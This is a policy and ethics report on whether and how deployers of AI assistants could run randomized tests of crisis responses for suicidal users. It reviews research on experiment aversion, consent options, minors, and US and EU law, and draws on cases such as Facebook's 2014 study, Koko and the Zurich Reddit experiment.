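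Participants' comments suggest a double standard about consent. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but in the four studies whose comments the team sorted by topic, 18% of those judging an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging a policy. Another 24% of those judging an experiment objected to experimenting on people or "playing with lives". Only one of the 791 people judging a policy raised that objection, although an untested policy puts lives at risk in the same way.

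Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that averages can create this pattern by themselves. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut one, but 60% will object to handing out the two at random, even if none of them has anything against randomization. Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed seven of the nine topics, estimating how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. The researchers also criticised the hospital story, because only the version with the experiment reveals that the director knows two ways to prevent deaths and will use just one for each patient.

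In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had 1,955 people rate and rank two policies and an experiment comparing them. In every scenario except the one about autonomous vehicles, people rated the experiment lower, on average, than whichever policy they liked less.

| Scenario | Rated the experiment below both policies | Ranked it best | Ranked it worst |
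|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic | 40% | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 46% | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 42% | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 22% | 42% | 31% |

About a quarter of participants accepted both policies but called the experiment inappropriate. More than a third ranked the experiment best, though, so people seem divided over experiments rather than almost all opposed to them.

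In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) reported seven further studies with 5,200 participants and concluded that the original results don't hold up across wordings, countries and recruitment platforms. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) pointed out that the one exact replication did find the aversion. The other six studies had changed too many details at once to tell which ones mattered.

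Vogt, Heck and colleagues later surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario and group, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives. Aversion was lowest for trials of Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because everybody knew that the experts didn't have the answer yet. That fits Meyer's suggestion, summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, to tell patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and ask for their help in finding out. But asking would not persuade everyone. Vogt and colleagues mention separate work in which substantial shares of people objected to such experiments even when told that participants would be asked for consent.

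People may also be more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the most moral option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When asked which option was most moral, only 39% of participants picked a randomized comparison of two ways to promote the programme. But when 500 other people cast votes that could determine how the programme treated 200 real households, 72% chose the comparison. These voters were choosing for somebody else, however, and some could earn money from the experiment's findings, so their position was closer to a deployer's than to a user's.

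So a sizeable minority probably objects to randomized tests of things they would otherwise accept. But none of these scenarios involved a suicidal person, and inconsistent attitudes don't prove that the tests are right. Someone could resolve the inconsistency by setting stricter standards for untested launches rather than looser ones for experiments. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

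### What someone in crisis can agree to

Consent means little unless the person has the capacity to give it. Clinicians usually check whether someone can understand the relevant information, apply it to their own situation, weigh the options and state a choice. Suicidal thoughts don't automatically remove these abilities, and the Dutch helpline and the French Messenger trial both obtained consent from people with suicidal thoughts. But intoxication, panic or psychosis can remove these abilities, and a deployer can't reliably detect these states from a few lines of text.

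Even someone with full capacity to consent may not feel free to refuse. If a consent form appears before the crisis line's number, they may think they have to consent to get the number. Without a form, they can avoid the experiment only by closing the app, which also means losing its help.

Companies often answer that users agreed to the terms of service. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer texts from people in crisis, relied on its terms when it shared anonymized conversations with academic researchers. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, quotes danah boyd, a former chair of its board. She knew that the terms "could contractually permit such use" but that nobody would read them. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer there, notes in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic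 Data-Sharing Partnerships"* that the same terms gave the organisation broad control of the data for any purpose, and that the data included the volunteers' words too.

Crisis Text Line defends its practice in *Response From Crisis Text Line*. Every conversation starts with a link to a policy that opens with a plain-language summary, and texters can have their data deleted by sending the word DELETE. In *Authors' Reply*, the researchers who had helped design the data-sharing programme acknowledge the limits of terms of service as a way to inform people, and rely mainly on review by ethics boards. Their defence is more honest because it doesn't depend on pretending that texters knew. But it is a defence of sharing records of past conversations, and a deployer that changes what a suicidal person reads would need a stronger one.

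The lack of consent looks worse when the organization stands to profit. Crisis Text Line had promised on its website that it would "NEVER" share data for commercial use. It later licensed its conversation data to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had created to make customer service software, and ended the arrangement in 2022, three days after Politico reported it. An AI deployer may also profit from a trial if the winning reply keeps people using the product or makes lawsuits less likely. Profit alone doesn't make the trial wrong, since drug companies profit from useful trials too. But it gives the deployer a reason to choose a flattering outcome measure and keep quiet about bad results, so users have more need for an outsider who can review the plan and the results.

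The last objection is that people who hear that a service experiments on its users in crisis may stop confiding in it, even if the participants consented. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. This is only indirect evidence that news of a trial would drive users away, because the survey was about automation, not experiments, and people who write to an AI assistant already know that it is software.

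Even if only a small share of users in crisis stopped confiding in the assistant after hearing about a trial, the number could be large. Suppose 100 million people heard about it and 0.15% of them, or 150,000, showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If 1% of those decided to tell the assistant nothing, that would be 1,500 people a week. Whether they were worse off would depend on how much the assistant had been helping them. Keeping the trial secret may prevent this for a while, but it makes the eventual discovery more damaging.

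### Four experiments that caused an outcry

The best-known controversy is over a study that Facebook and Cornell researchers published in 2014. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, the researchers randomly assigned 700,000 users to see slightly more positive language in their news feeds for a week, slightly more negative language, or no change. They wanted to know whether emotions spread between users. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argues in *AIN’T JUST THE MEAT IT IS ALSO THE MOTION* that the study went wrong by not getting informed consent.

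Dietvorst and colleagues think instead that people disliked what Facebook did to its users, whether or not it did so at random. This seems at least partly right. Hardly anyone would have accepted making everybody's feed gloomier, so the study doesn't meet the condition that both arms be acceptable if applied to everyone. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and may have worsened some users' moods without anybody checking, but that does little to justify worsening them deliberately without users' knowledge.

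In 2017, Facebook began using AI to find posts that suggested suicidal thoughts, and its reviewers could ask emergency services to check on the person. Facebook introduced this programme without a published trial and without asking users. A false alarm could bring the police to someone's door, which is far more intrusive than showing them gloomier posts for a week, as the 2014 study did. If Facebook had introduced the programme in different regions in random order, as Gould did with training at crisis centres, the public might now know whether it prevents suicide attempts. Someone who condemns the 2014 study for experimenting on people without consent should find the untested launch troubling too.

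Koko's first controversy of 2023 was over messages written with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. In a brief test in October 2022, people answering others on Koko's peer-support platform could ask GPT-3 to draft a reply, which they could edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, later wrote on Twitter that the messages had scored well but had stopped working when people learned a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people seeking help.

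Morris told Gizmodo in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that the "people" were he and his team. He said users had known all along, because Koko explained the feature when they joined and labelled each message as written with its bot. He told Vice in *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that a university study of this kind would be exempt from the usual consent rules. No ethics board had reviewed Koko's test. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that people seeking mental health support are vulnerable, and that anyone going beyond standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Caplan complained in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that starting this way would offend both practitioners and potential users and set back AI in mental health.

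Neither account describes Koko assigning the AI's help at random. The helpers chose whether to use it. People were angry about an unproven tool, the lack of review and the apparent deception, and would have made the same complaints if Koko had launched the feature for everyone. If the labels were as clear as Morris says, recipients were notified, but they could refuse only by leaving a message unread.

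The second controversy concerns a trial much closer to what a deployer might run. Koko compared a one-minute safety-planning exercise with a crisis-line number. It reached young adults through certain keywords in their posts on platforms such as Tumblr, showed them its privacy policy and terms, asked what was wrong, and then randomly assigned them to the exercise or the number. Stony Brook University's review office decided that the university's researchers weren't studying human subjects, because they only analysed de-identified data that Koko had collected.

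Researchers at the University of Zurich spent months posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. The experiment became public in 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harm, that telling users would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal.

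The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first, but could not accept someone manipulating members. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, worried that the forum might not serve its purpose if members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. That harm reaches even members who never read one of the comments. As with Facebook's gloomier feeds, the experimenters would have been wrong to do this to everybody, and assigning people at random would not have made it better or worse.

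Koko's crisis trial is harder to fault. The control group got roughly what social networks already show users in crisis, and the other group got an exercise that many clinicians would consider sensible. The main remaining objection is that Koko didn't ask users first.

### Would a consent form have kept people from help?

Morris defended the trial by saying that asking for consent at that moment would have made many people leave before they reached any help. He also said that social media companies do too little for users at risk, and that he wanted to give the companies evidence for something better than a phone number.

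Caplan called it completely unethical to try unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute said Koko had no way to protect users who felt worse because of the exchange, and he asked whether anyone knew if participants had later died by suicide. He also doubted that the data were safely anonymous, because Koko had collected demographic details.

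Morris is probably right that a consent form would drive some people away. In the Dutch trial, more than a third of participants closed the page before finishing a short exercise, even though they had all volunteered. But this only shows that a form shouldn't come before the help. Koko could have shown everyone the crisis line first and then asked who was willing to try something else. Instead, people in the exercise arm got the crisis line number on the last page, after a series of questions, so anyone who gave up halfway may have missed it. That is a worse flaw than the missing form, and Koko could have fixed it without asking for consent.

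Taken literally, Caplan's objection would also rule out showing a hotline number, which is largely unproven too. Perakslis's objection is harder to answer, because a participant who has signed a perfect consent form can still get worse, and somebody needs to notice. When asked about longer-term effects, Morris said that Koko had looked at them and that the usual practice involves no such follow-up. But the usual practice is a low standard for anyone adding something new, because the addition can lead to worse outcomes. In the trial by Simon and colleagues, adding a skills programme to usual care did worse than usual care alone.

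### Asking before, afterwards or in general

A deployer could ask users while they are well. During account setup, or later in the settings, it could explain that it sometimes compares crisis responses and invite people to take part if they are ever in crisis. Of all the substitutes, this comes closest to real consent, because users can think it over and say no without losing anything. McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018), in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, make similar recommendations for hospitals that use AI to predict suicide risk. They want consent to expire, with hospitals asking patients again each year as the technology changes. Expiry would suit assistants even better, because deployers often replace their models.

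Such a trial could recruit enough people even if few agreed. If 1.5 million users show signs of suicidal planning each week and 2% of them had opted in, 30,000 would be eligible. But they might not be representative of other users. Meyer and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for experiments may like research more than others do, and that effects found in volunteers often shrink in the wider population.

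The bias could reverse the result. Suppose an invitation to make a safety plan raises the share of trusting users who contact someone by four percentage points and lowers it among distrustful users by two. If 90% of the volunteers are trusting, the invitation will raise the overall share by 3.4 points in the trial. But if only 30% of all flagged users are trusting, giving the invitation to everyone will lower the share by 0.2 points. These figures are invented, but Koko's users often gave fear of the police as a reason for not contacting a crisis service, and people with that fear seem unlikely to sign up for a company's study of suicidal users.

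Asking for consent afterwards avoids burdening users during a crisis. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends debriefing people at the end of an experiment when telling them in advance would spoil it. A user who learns what happened can ask questions, complain and withdraw their data. They can't undo the reply they received, so asking afterwards protects their privacy better than their safety. The debriefing message also needs care, because it reminds the user of a crisis and someone else might see it on their phone.

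Late consent can also distort the comparison. Suppose each arm has 1,000 users, and 100 of them get worse. If one reply leaves half of those 100 so angry that they withdraw their data, only 50 of 950 people in that arm will appear to have got worse, or 5.3%, against 10% in the other, and the more offensive reply will look safer. People who died or never opened the consent message will be missing from the data too. A deployer would at least have to report how many people in each arm refused or didn't answer.

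General notice with an opt-out gives the most representative sample, because few people change default settings. It lets people who strongly object opt out, and it makes a later scandal less likely because the company has already disclosed the testing. But it protects only people who see the notice. A line in the terms of service would repeat Crisis Text Line's mistake. A deployer could instead show all users a short message with an opt-out switch, well away from any crisis, and publish a list of current and past tests. Anyone who opts out must still get the full standard response. McKernan and colleagues argue that patients should be able to opt out of AI monitoring even if this makes the system more complex. The sample would still lack the users most concerned about privacy, so the deployer couldn't learn how the response affects them.

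Publishing the tests has a downside for the company. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes a large experiment in which a widely used policy did not work. Americans who heard about this still supported policy experiments, but they trusted the institution responsible less. A deployer that reveals that its banner had no effect should expect to lose trust too, which may explain why so many companies don't publish their results.

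People who have been suicidal can also review a test before it starts. They can't consent for anyone else, but they may notice that a reply sounds dismissive or that a follow-up message would frighten someone. McKernan and colleagues would also consult bereaved relatives and carers. The Reddit moderators could have spoken for their forum if the Zurich researchers had approached them. An assistant's users have no such representatives, so a deployer would have to recruit a panel and give it the power to reject an arm of the test.

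Consultation doesn't change who enters the trial, but the panel is also biased, because it includes only people who survived and are willing to talk about it. Its members will also be better at judging what is acceptable than what works. People with such experience helped design the tailored Australian web pages, for example, and those pages brought no benefit.

The remaining option is to randomize users before asking for their consent. The deployer randomly chooses which users to offer the new programme, and only those who accept receive it, as in the trial by Simon and colleagues. But users do not consent to receiving the offer, and those in the control arm have no say over the use of their data. The skills programme also showed that an offer can be unsafe even when users are free to decline it.

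This design keeps the two groups comparable as long as the researchers count everyone they assigned, including those who declined. However, refusals shrink the measured difference between the groups. If 31% accept, as they did with Simon's care management programme, and the programme lowers a risk by four percentage points only for them, the difference between the groups is about 1.2 points. Detecting that takes roughly ten times as many participants as if everyone accepted (1/0.31²), which a deployer with millions of users could manage. The design suits anything a user can turn down, such as a safety plan or an invitation to name a trusted contact. It doesn't work for the wording of a reply, because users have already read the words before they could decline them. For wording, general notice and a panel's approval are the most practical protection.

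### Minors

A teenager's consent counts for less than an adult's, and the usual remedy, a parent's permission, can backfire. Asking a parent during a crisis tells them that their child may be suicidal. Some teenagers would stop talking to the assistant to prevent that, and for others the parent is part of the danger. If only teenagers with supportive parents took part, researchers would learn little about teenagers without that support.

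Reierson criticises the Crisis Text Line researchers for hardly addressing minors, although research on children has stricter rules. The researchers answer in *Authors' Reply* that ethics boards play a critical role in protecting minors. Boards sometimes relax the requirements. An ethics committee at the University of Auckland waived written consent for *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, a study of messages to a text helpline. But that study used conversations that had already taken place, so the waiver is not a precedent for an experiment that changes what a suicidal fifteen-year-old reads.

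Results from adults may not apply to minors. The Sydney classes taught skills from an established adult therapy, yet left young adolescents worse off. So if every trial excludes minors, as French rules required the Messenger study to do, deployers will keep changing how their AI responds to teenagers in crisis without knowing the effect.

A deployer should still begin with adults and exclude accounts that probably belong to minors, whatever age the user gave. If it later has good reason to test something on teenagers, it could ask parents for permission when they link accounts, long before any crisis, and ask the teenager separately. Either the parent or the teenager should be able to refuse, and the parent shouldn't learn from the study that the child was flagged. For teenagers whose parents never link an account, a deployer has no good substitute for consent. It should not randomize their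 crisis responses unless an independent ethics board with expertise in adolescent suicide has approved the specific comparison.

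## Which laws and review rules apply when a company runs the test?

In the United States, federal research law usually doesn't require a company that pays for its own test of crisis responses to get an ethics board's approval or its users' consent. The main federal rule applies to research that the government funds or regulates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for medical products, which general-purpose assistants mostly don't claim to be. A few states also require review of private research. The tightest limits come from recent chatbot laws that were not written for research. They require a crisis referral for suicidal users, so every trial arm must include one. In Europe, the law on health data is probably the biggest obstacle.

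### When the Common Rule applies

Many federal agencies share a policy on research with people, known as the Common Rule. The version used by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is Part 46 of Title 45 of the federal regulations. According to *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, the rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Coverage depends on who funds the study, so a deployer with other government income, such as software sales to the Pentagon, can still test banners without following the rule. If it accepted a federal grant for a trial of crisis responses, it would need a review board's approval before starting.

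Apart from the question of funding, such a trial fits the rule's definitions well. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, and intervention includes manipulating the person's environment for research purposes. Changing the reply a user reads would count as an intervention. The trial would also meet the rule's definition of a clinical trial, because it assigns people to interventions in advance to see how those interventions affect their behaviour or health.

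A company might argue that it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge because it only wants to choose between two banners for its own product. That is plausible for a narrow test, but less so for one meant to find out what helps suicidal people. Keeping the results private doesn't settle the matter, because the definition of research depends on what the study is designed to do. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said the company's GPT-3 test "would be exempt" from consent requirements because he did not plan to publish. The rule has no exemption for unpublished studies. It does exempt some harmless behavioural experiments, but only with adults who agree in advance. Morris would have had a better argument if he had said that the rule didn't apply at all. Edwards's article first suggested that the law required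 consent, but was later corrected to say that Part 46 covers only federal research.

In 2015 the federal government proposed extending its human-subjects rule to privately funded clinical trials at institutions that receive federal research money, but it dropped the idea from the final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Even the proposal would not have covered a company that receives no such money.

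### How a university can analyse the data without reviewing the experiment

Universities have obligations under the Common Rule, but a partnership with a company can leave an experiment without any review. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explains that Facebook didn't have to follow federal research rules when it altered users' news feeds, because it received no federal research funding and wasn't seeking approval for a drug or device. Cornell's review board decided that it had nothing to review because the university's researcher had "access only to results" and so was "not directly engaged in human research", according to a statement quoted in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014).

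This reasoning follows HHS's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions*, under which a university is generally engaged in a study if its staff, for that study, obtain data by intervening or interacting with participants, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent. A professor who helps plan an experiment and later receives a spreadsheet of totals does none of these things.

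A second route covers data in which a code replaces each person's name. HHS's *Coded Private Information or Specimens Use in Research* (2008) treats work on such data as not involving human subjects if the data were not collected through an interaction or intervention specifically for the proposed study and the researchers cannot readily identify anyone. The second condition is met, for example, if the company has agreed never to give the researchers the key to the code.

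A university that receives old logs of crisis conversations can meet both conditions. It would struggle to meet them in a randomized trial that it planned with the company, because the company would have changed what people read in order to produce the data. The guidance also counts company employees as investigators if they help analyse the results or write the paper, and those employees may be able to identify users. De-identified data alone may therefore not have been enough to justify Stony Brook's decision that its researchers weren't studying human subjects in the Koko trial.

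HHS wrote both documents for studies that it conducts or supports. At least one institution must count as engaged in those studies, so a review board normally reviews the experiment. When the partner is a company outside the rule, the experiment may go unreviewed. A university can adopt a stricter policy. Duke University Health System's *Research Subject to the DUHS HRPP* (2026) covers research that the health system's employees conduct or direct using its property or facilities, regardless of who funds it, but makes an exception when its board decides that the work falls under HHS's examples of not being engaged. To close the gap, a university would have to review every experiment that its staff help design.

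### Would a board let a company skip consent?

When a board does review a trial, it can waive consent only if it finds that the study meets five conditions listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The hardest condition for a crisis-response test to meet is that the research must involve no more than minimal risk, which means that the anticipated harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

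Whose daily life counts is open to interpretation. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* uses the daily life of an average person in the general population as its benchmark. This prevents researchers from justifying a dangerous study by choosing people whose lives are already dangerous, as a company might do by arguing that its test adds little to the serious danger people in crisis already face. A study of suicidal people isn't automatically risky under this benchmark, because the definition concerns the harm anticipated in the research, not the harm they would face anyway.

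It is harder to tell which harms the research causes when both arms are standard. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections took a strict view in its 2014 draft guidance on trials of standard treatments. If a trial changes which treatment some people get, the difference in risk between the treatments counts as a risk of the research, even though doctors already use both. By that reasoning, a deployer can't call its test risk-free just because it could lawfully have given either reply to everyone.

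A board could still accept a comparison of two supportive wordings that both give the crisis line immediately, if clinicians and people who have been suicidal see no reason to expect more harm from either. A follow-up question about suicidal thoughts may also qualify, since clinicians routinely ask such questions. Hiding the banner almost certainly would not qualify, because someone might die as a result, even if the added risk for each person were tiny.

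Minimal risk is hardest to judge when a test adds something to the AI's response, because the judgment depends on what harm a board can anticipate. Simon and colleagues' skills programme had looked harmless, but patients offered it were more likely to harm themselves than patients who were not. Boards should therefore hesitate before treating an optional exercise as minimal risk. Alerting a relative is riskier still, because it can expose the user to a hostile family.

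The second condition is that the research could not "practicably" be carried out without the waiver. A consent form at the height of a crisis may be impracticable, but a large deployer could ask users while they are well and still recruit enough people. It would therefore have to show that volunteers would respond too differently from other users to represent them, which is plausible for people who fear the police. Saying that consent would be slow or embarrassing is not enough.

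The next condition is that a study may use identifiable information only if the research would be impracticable without it. A deployer needs some way to connect each user's assigned reply with what happened later, but it can often do this inside its own systems and give researchers only counts. Full transcripts are harder to justify, because people in crisis name relatives, schools and employers. If the deployer wanted to link users to hospital records, the hospital would also have to follow HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. Rethinking Clinical Trials explains that a HIPAA waiver requires a plan to protect and destroy identifiers and an assurance that nobody will reuse the records.

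The waiver also must not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. A trial that withheld a referral required by state law would fail this requirement, whatever its scientific value. Finally, researchers must give participants further information afterwards whenever appropriate. For a change of wording, a public notice and summary of the results might be enough, without a private message to each user.

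### When the FDA has a say

The FDA's research rules cover clinical investigations of products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Its consent rules used to be stricter than the Common Rule, but a 2023 rule allows review boards to waive consent for minimal-risk studies. The law authorizing this change also requires safeguards for participants' rights, safety and welfare. After public comment, the FDA added the condition on identifiable information so that its conditions for a waiver match the Common Rule's five.

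A separate exception covers emergency research, such as trials of treatments for cardiac arrest. It applies only when patients have a life-threatening condition, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and patients can't consent because of their medical condition. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand, tell the public about the study and set up an independent committee to monitor it. HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs* lists a similar HHS waiver among the routes to research without consent. Neither suits a typical crisis-response test, because someone typing coherent messages about suicide may be in grave danger but still able to consent or refuse.

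The FDA's rules apply only if the function under test is a medical device. Under federal law, software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. A deployer whose general assistant gives out crisis hotline numbers has a good case that its assistant isn't a device. That case would be much weaker if the deployer advertised the assistant's crisis response as a treatment for suicidal patients.

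The boundary is not clear-cut for referrals. For its November 2025 meeting on generative AI in mental health, the agency defined digital mental health devices to include some that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). A banner connecting someone with a counsellor has that effect. But the definition also requires an intention to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also records the committee chair's statement that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools.

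The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults. It wanted patients to have a plan for what to do if they got worse, and suggested a one-tap button to reach further help, including emergency services. It said that studies should account for missed cases and adverse events, and doubted that people left on a waiting list would make a good control group. For children and adolescents, it wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists. This advice concerns devices, but most of it also applies to a crisis trial on an ordinary assistant.

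Speakers from the public disagreed about what the FDA should regulate. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient wanted it to regulate AI companions as devices because many young people already use them for mental health support. Thomas Hull, who works on a psychology chatbot called Ash, argued that low-risk wellness products didn't need burdensome new rules. Diana Zuckerman of the research group NCHR replied, in effect, that someone who uses a wellness product for a mild problem may soon be in crisis. Her argument is the strongest of the three for general-purpose assistants, because their makers can't know in advance which conversations will become dangerous.

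The agency had not settled this by late 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally, asking how it should assess their risks and monitor them after release. The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The business lobby supports that approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. By November, the agency had received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

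Moen (2026), writing for the maker of a mental health app, says in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* that none of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen also says that nothing public followed the committee's meeting, but this overlooks the August paper, although that paper isn't specific to mental health.

If a crisis response counted as a medical device, the rules for testing it would depend partly on the test's purpose. The FDA exempts consumer preference tests of devices from its investigational rules if they don't put people at risk and aren't meant to determine safety or effectiveness. A company could therefore test which banner users prefer more easily than which one keeps them safe, even though safety matters more.

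### States that review private research

The Common Rule leaves stricter state laws in force. Maryland's is the most important for a deployer, because it requires anyone doing research on people in the state to follow the federal protections, regardless of who funds the research. After the Facebook study, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry asked Maryland's attorney general to apply this law to Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. A company running a national trial will have users in Maryland unless it excludes them. The company could still argue that a product test isn't research under the federal definition, but private funding alone would not exempt it.

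Virginia also requires a committee to review much research on people that federal rules don't cover. New York's law is narrower, covering medical and psychological research that involves an intervention "upon the body" of the subject. A change in an AI's wording probably doesn't qualify. California's law on medical experiments covers withholding medical treatment for reasons other than the patient's health. A deployer would probably argue that a crisis banner isn't medical treatment, but that argument would be unwise if the deployer advertises the banner as clinically designed.

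### Which control arms the chatbot laws rule out

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to publish its details. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address such expressions, including by referring users to a crisis service. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026.

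Whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion depends on each law's wording. California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An assistant that has memory and that many people confide in could easily meet this definition, so a deployer would take a risk by assuming it doesn't.

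The table applies the California and New York requirements to test arms that a deployer might consider. The laws don't mention randomized tests, and the less certain entries are interpretations that no court has confirmed.

| Proposed arm | Likely position under the two laws |
|---|---|
| No referral | Ruled out |
| Different wording, with a crisis line in every arm | Allowed |
| A referral plus a safety plan or an invitation to name a contact | Allowed |
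| No banner, but the reply always gives the crisis line | Probably allowed if the reply is reliable |
| A breathing or grounding exercise before the crisis line | Risky if users can leave before seeing the referral |
| A classifier that deliberately misses more users | Risky, because some would get no referral |

Repeated referrals are harder to classify. One of the most useful trials a deployer could run would test what an assistant should do after a user declines help. But if the user mentions suicide again, California's law, read literally, could require another notification. The deployer could keep a crisis line visible in every arm and vary only whether the assistant mentions it again in conversation.

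An Illinois law passed in 2025 also limits what an assistant can do beyond referring users to help. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A short coping exercise isn't necessarily therapy, but a test arm in which the assistant conducts a structured treatment could be.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts and leave out personal information. The count will be hard to interpret during a trial. If one arm shows the notification three times and the other shows it once, the first will have a higher count even if the repetition helps nobody.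 New York doesn't require a comparable annual report, but its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### Europe

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for real-world testing, aimed at high-risk systems not yet on the market. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of such a system must submit a plan to a national authority, register the test and usually finish within six months, extendable once by another six. Participants must give informed consent beforehand and may withdraw at any time. The provider must protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Unlike the American rules, the Act has no general waiver for minimal-risk tests.

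The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for sending emergency services. An ordinary assistant isn't automatically high-risk because suicidal people use it. A deployer would probably be covered if it used its classifier to decide whom an ambulance should reach first, but not if it only changed a phone banner. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation and distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and changing those on real-world testing, so the dates set in 2024 are no longer reliable.

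Data protection law applies whatever the system's risk category. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about mental health is health data, and the EU's highest court has interpreted such sensitive categories to include facts that someone can infer from other data. A flag for suspected suicidal thoughts is therefore probably health data, even if the classifier is wrong. The deployer needs a general legal basis for processing it and an exception that permits the use of health data.

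Explicit consent is the clearest exception for a trial. Another exception, for protecting someone's life, applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it may cover an emergency alert but is unlikely to cover a month of statistical analysis. The research exception depends on EU or national law with suitable safeguards, so a company can't invoke it just by calling an A/B test research. The GDPR would also require the company to assess the risks to users' privacy before starting a large trial that uses suicidal people's messages.

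National law may also require an ethics review. France requires one for health research on people, even when a private company funds it. A deployer could avoid these obligations by testing only in the United States, but the results might not apply to European users, whose crisis services and fears about seeking help differ.

### What a trial record could do in court

Families have already sued AI companies over suicides, and both sides use the companies' records. In a suit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. We can't tell from either number whether a different response would have helped him. A test comparing responses might provide evidence on that, so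 a company's lawyers could have reasons both to want one and to fear it.

A company can use a well-run trial to show that it took reasonable care. It could point to an independent review, explain why it chose one response over another, and show that it acted quickly on the result. If a plaintiff said that a different banner would have prevented a death, a large trial that found no difference between the banners would help the defence.

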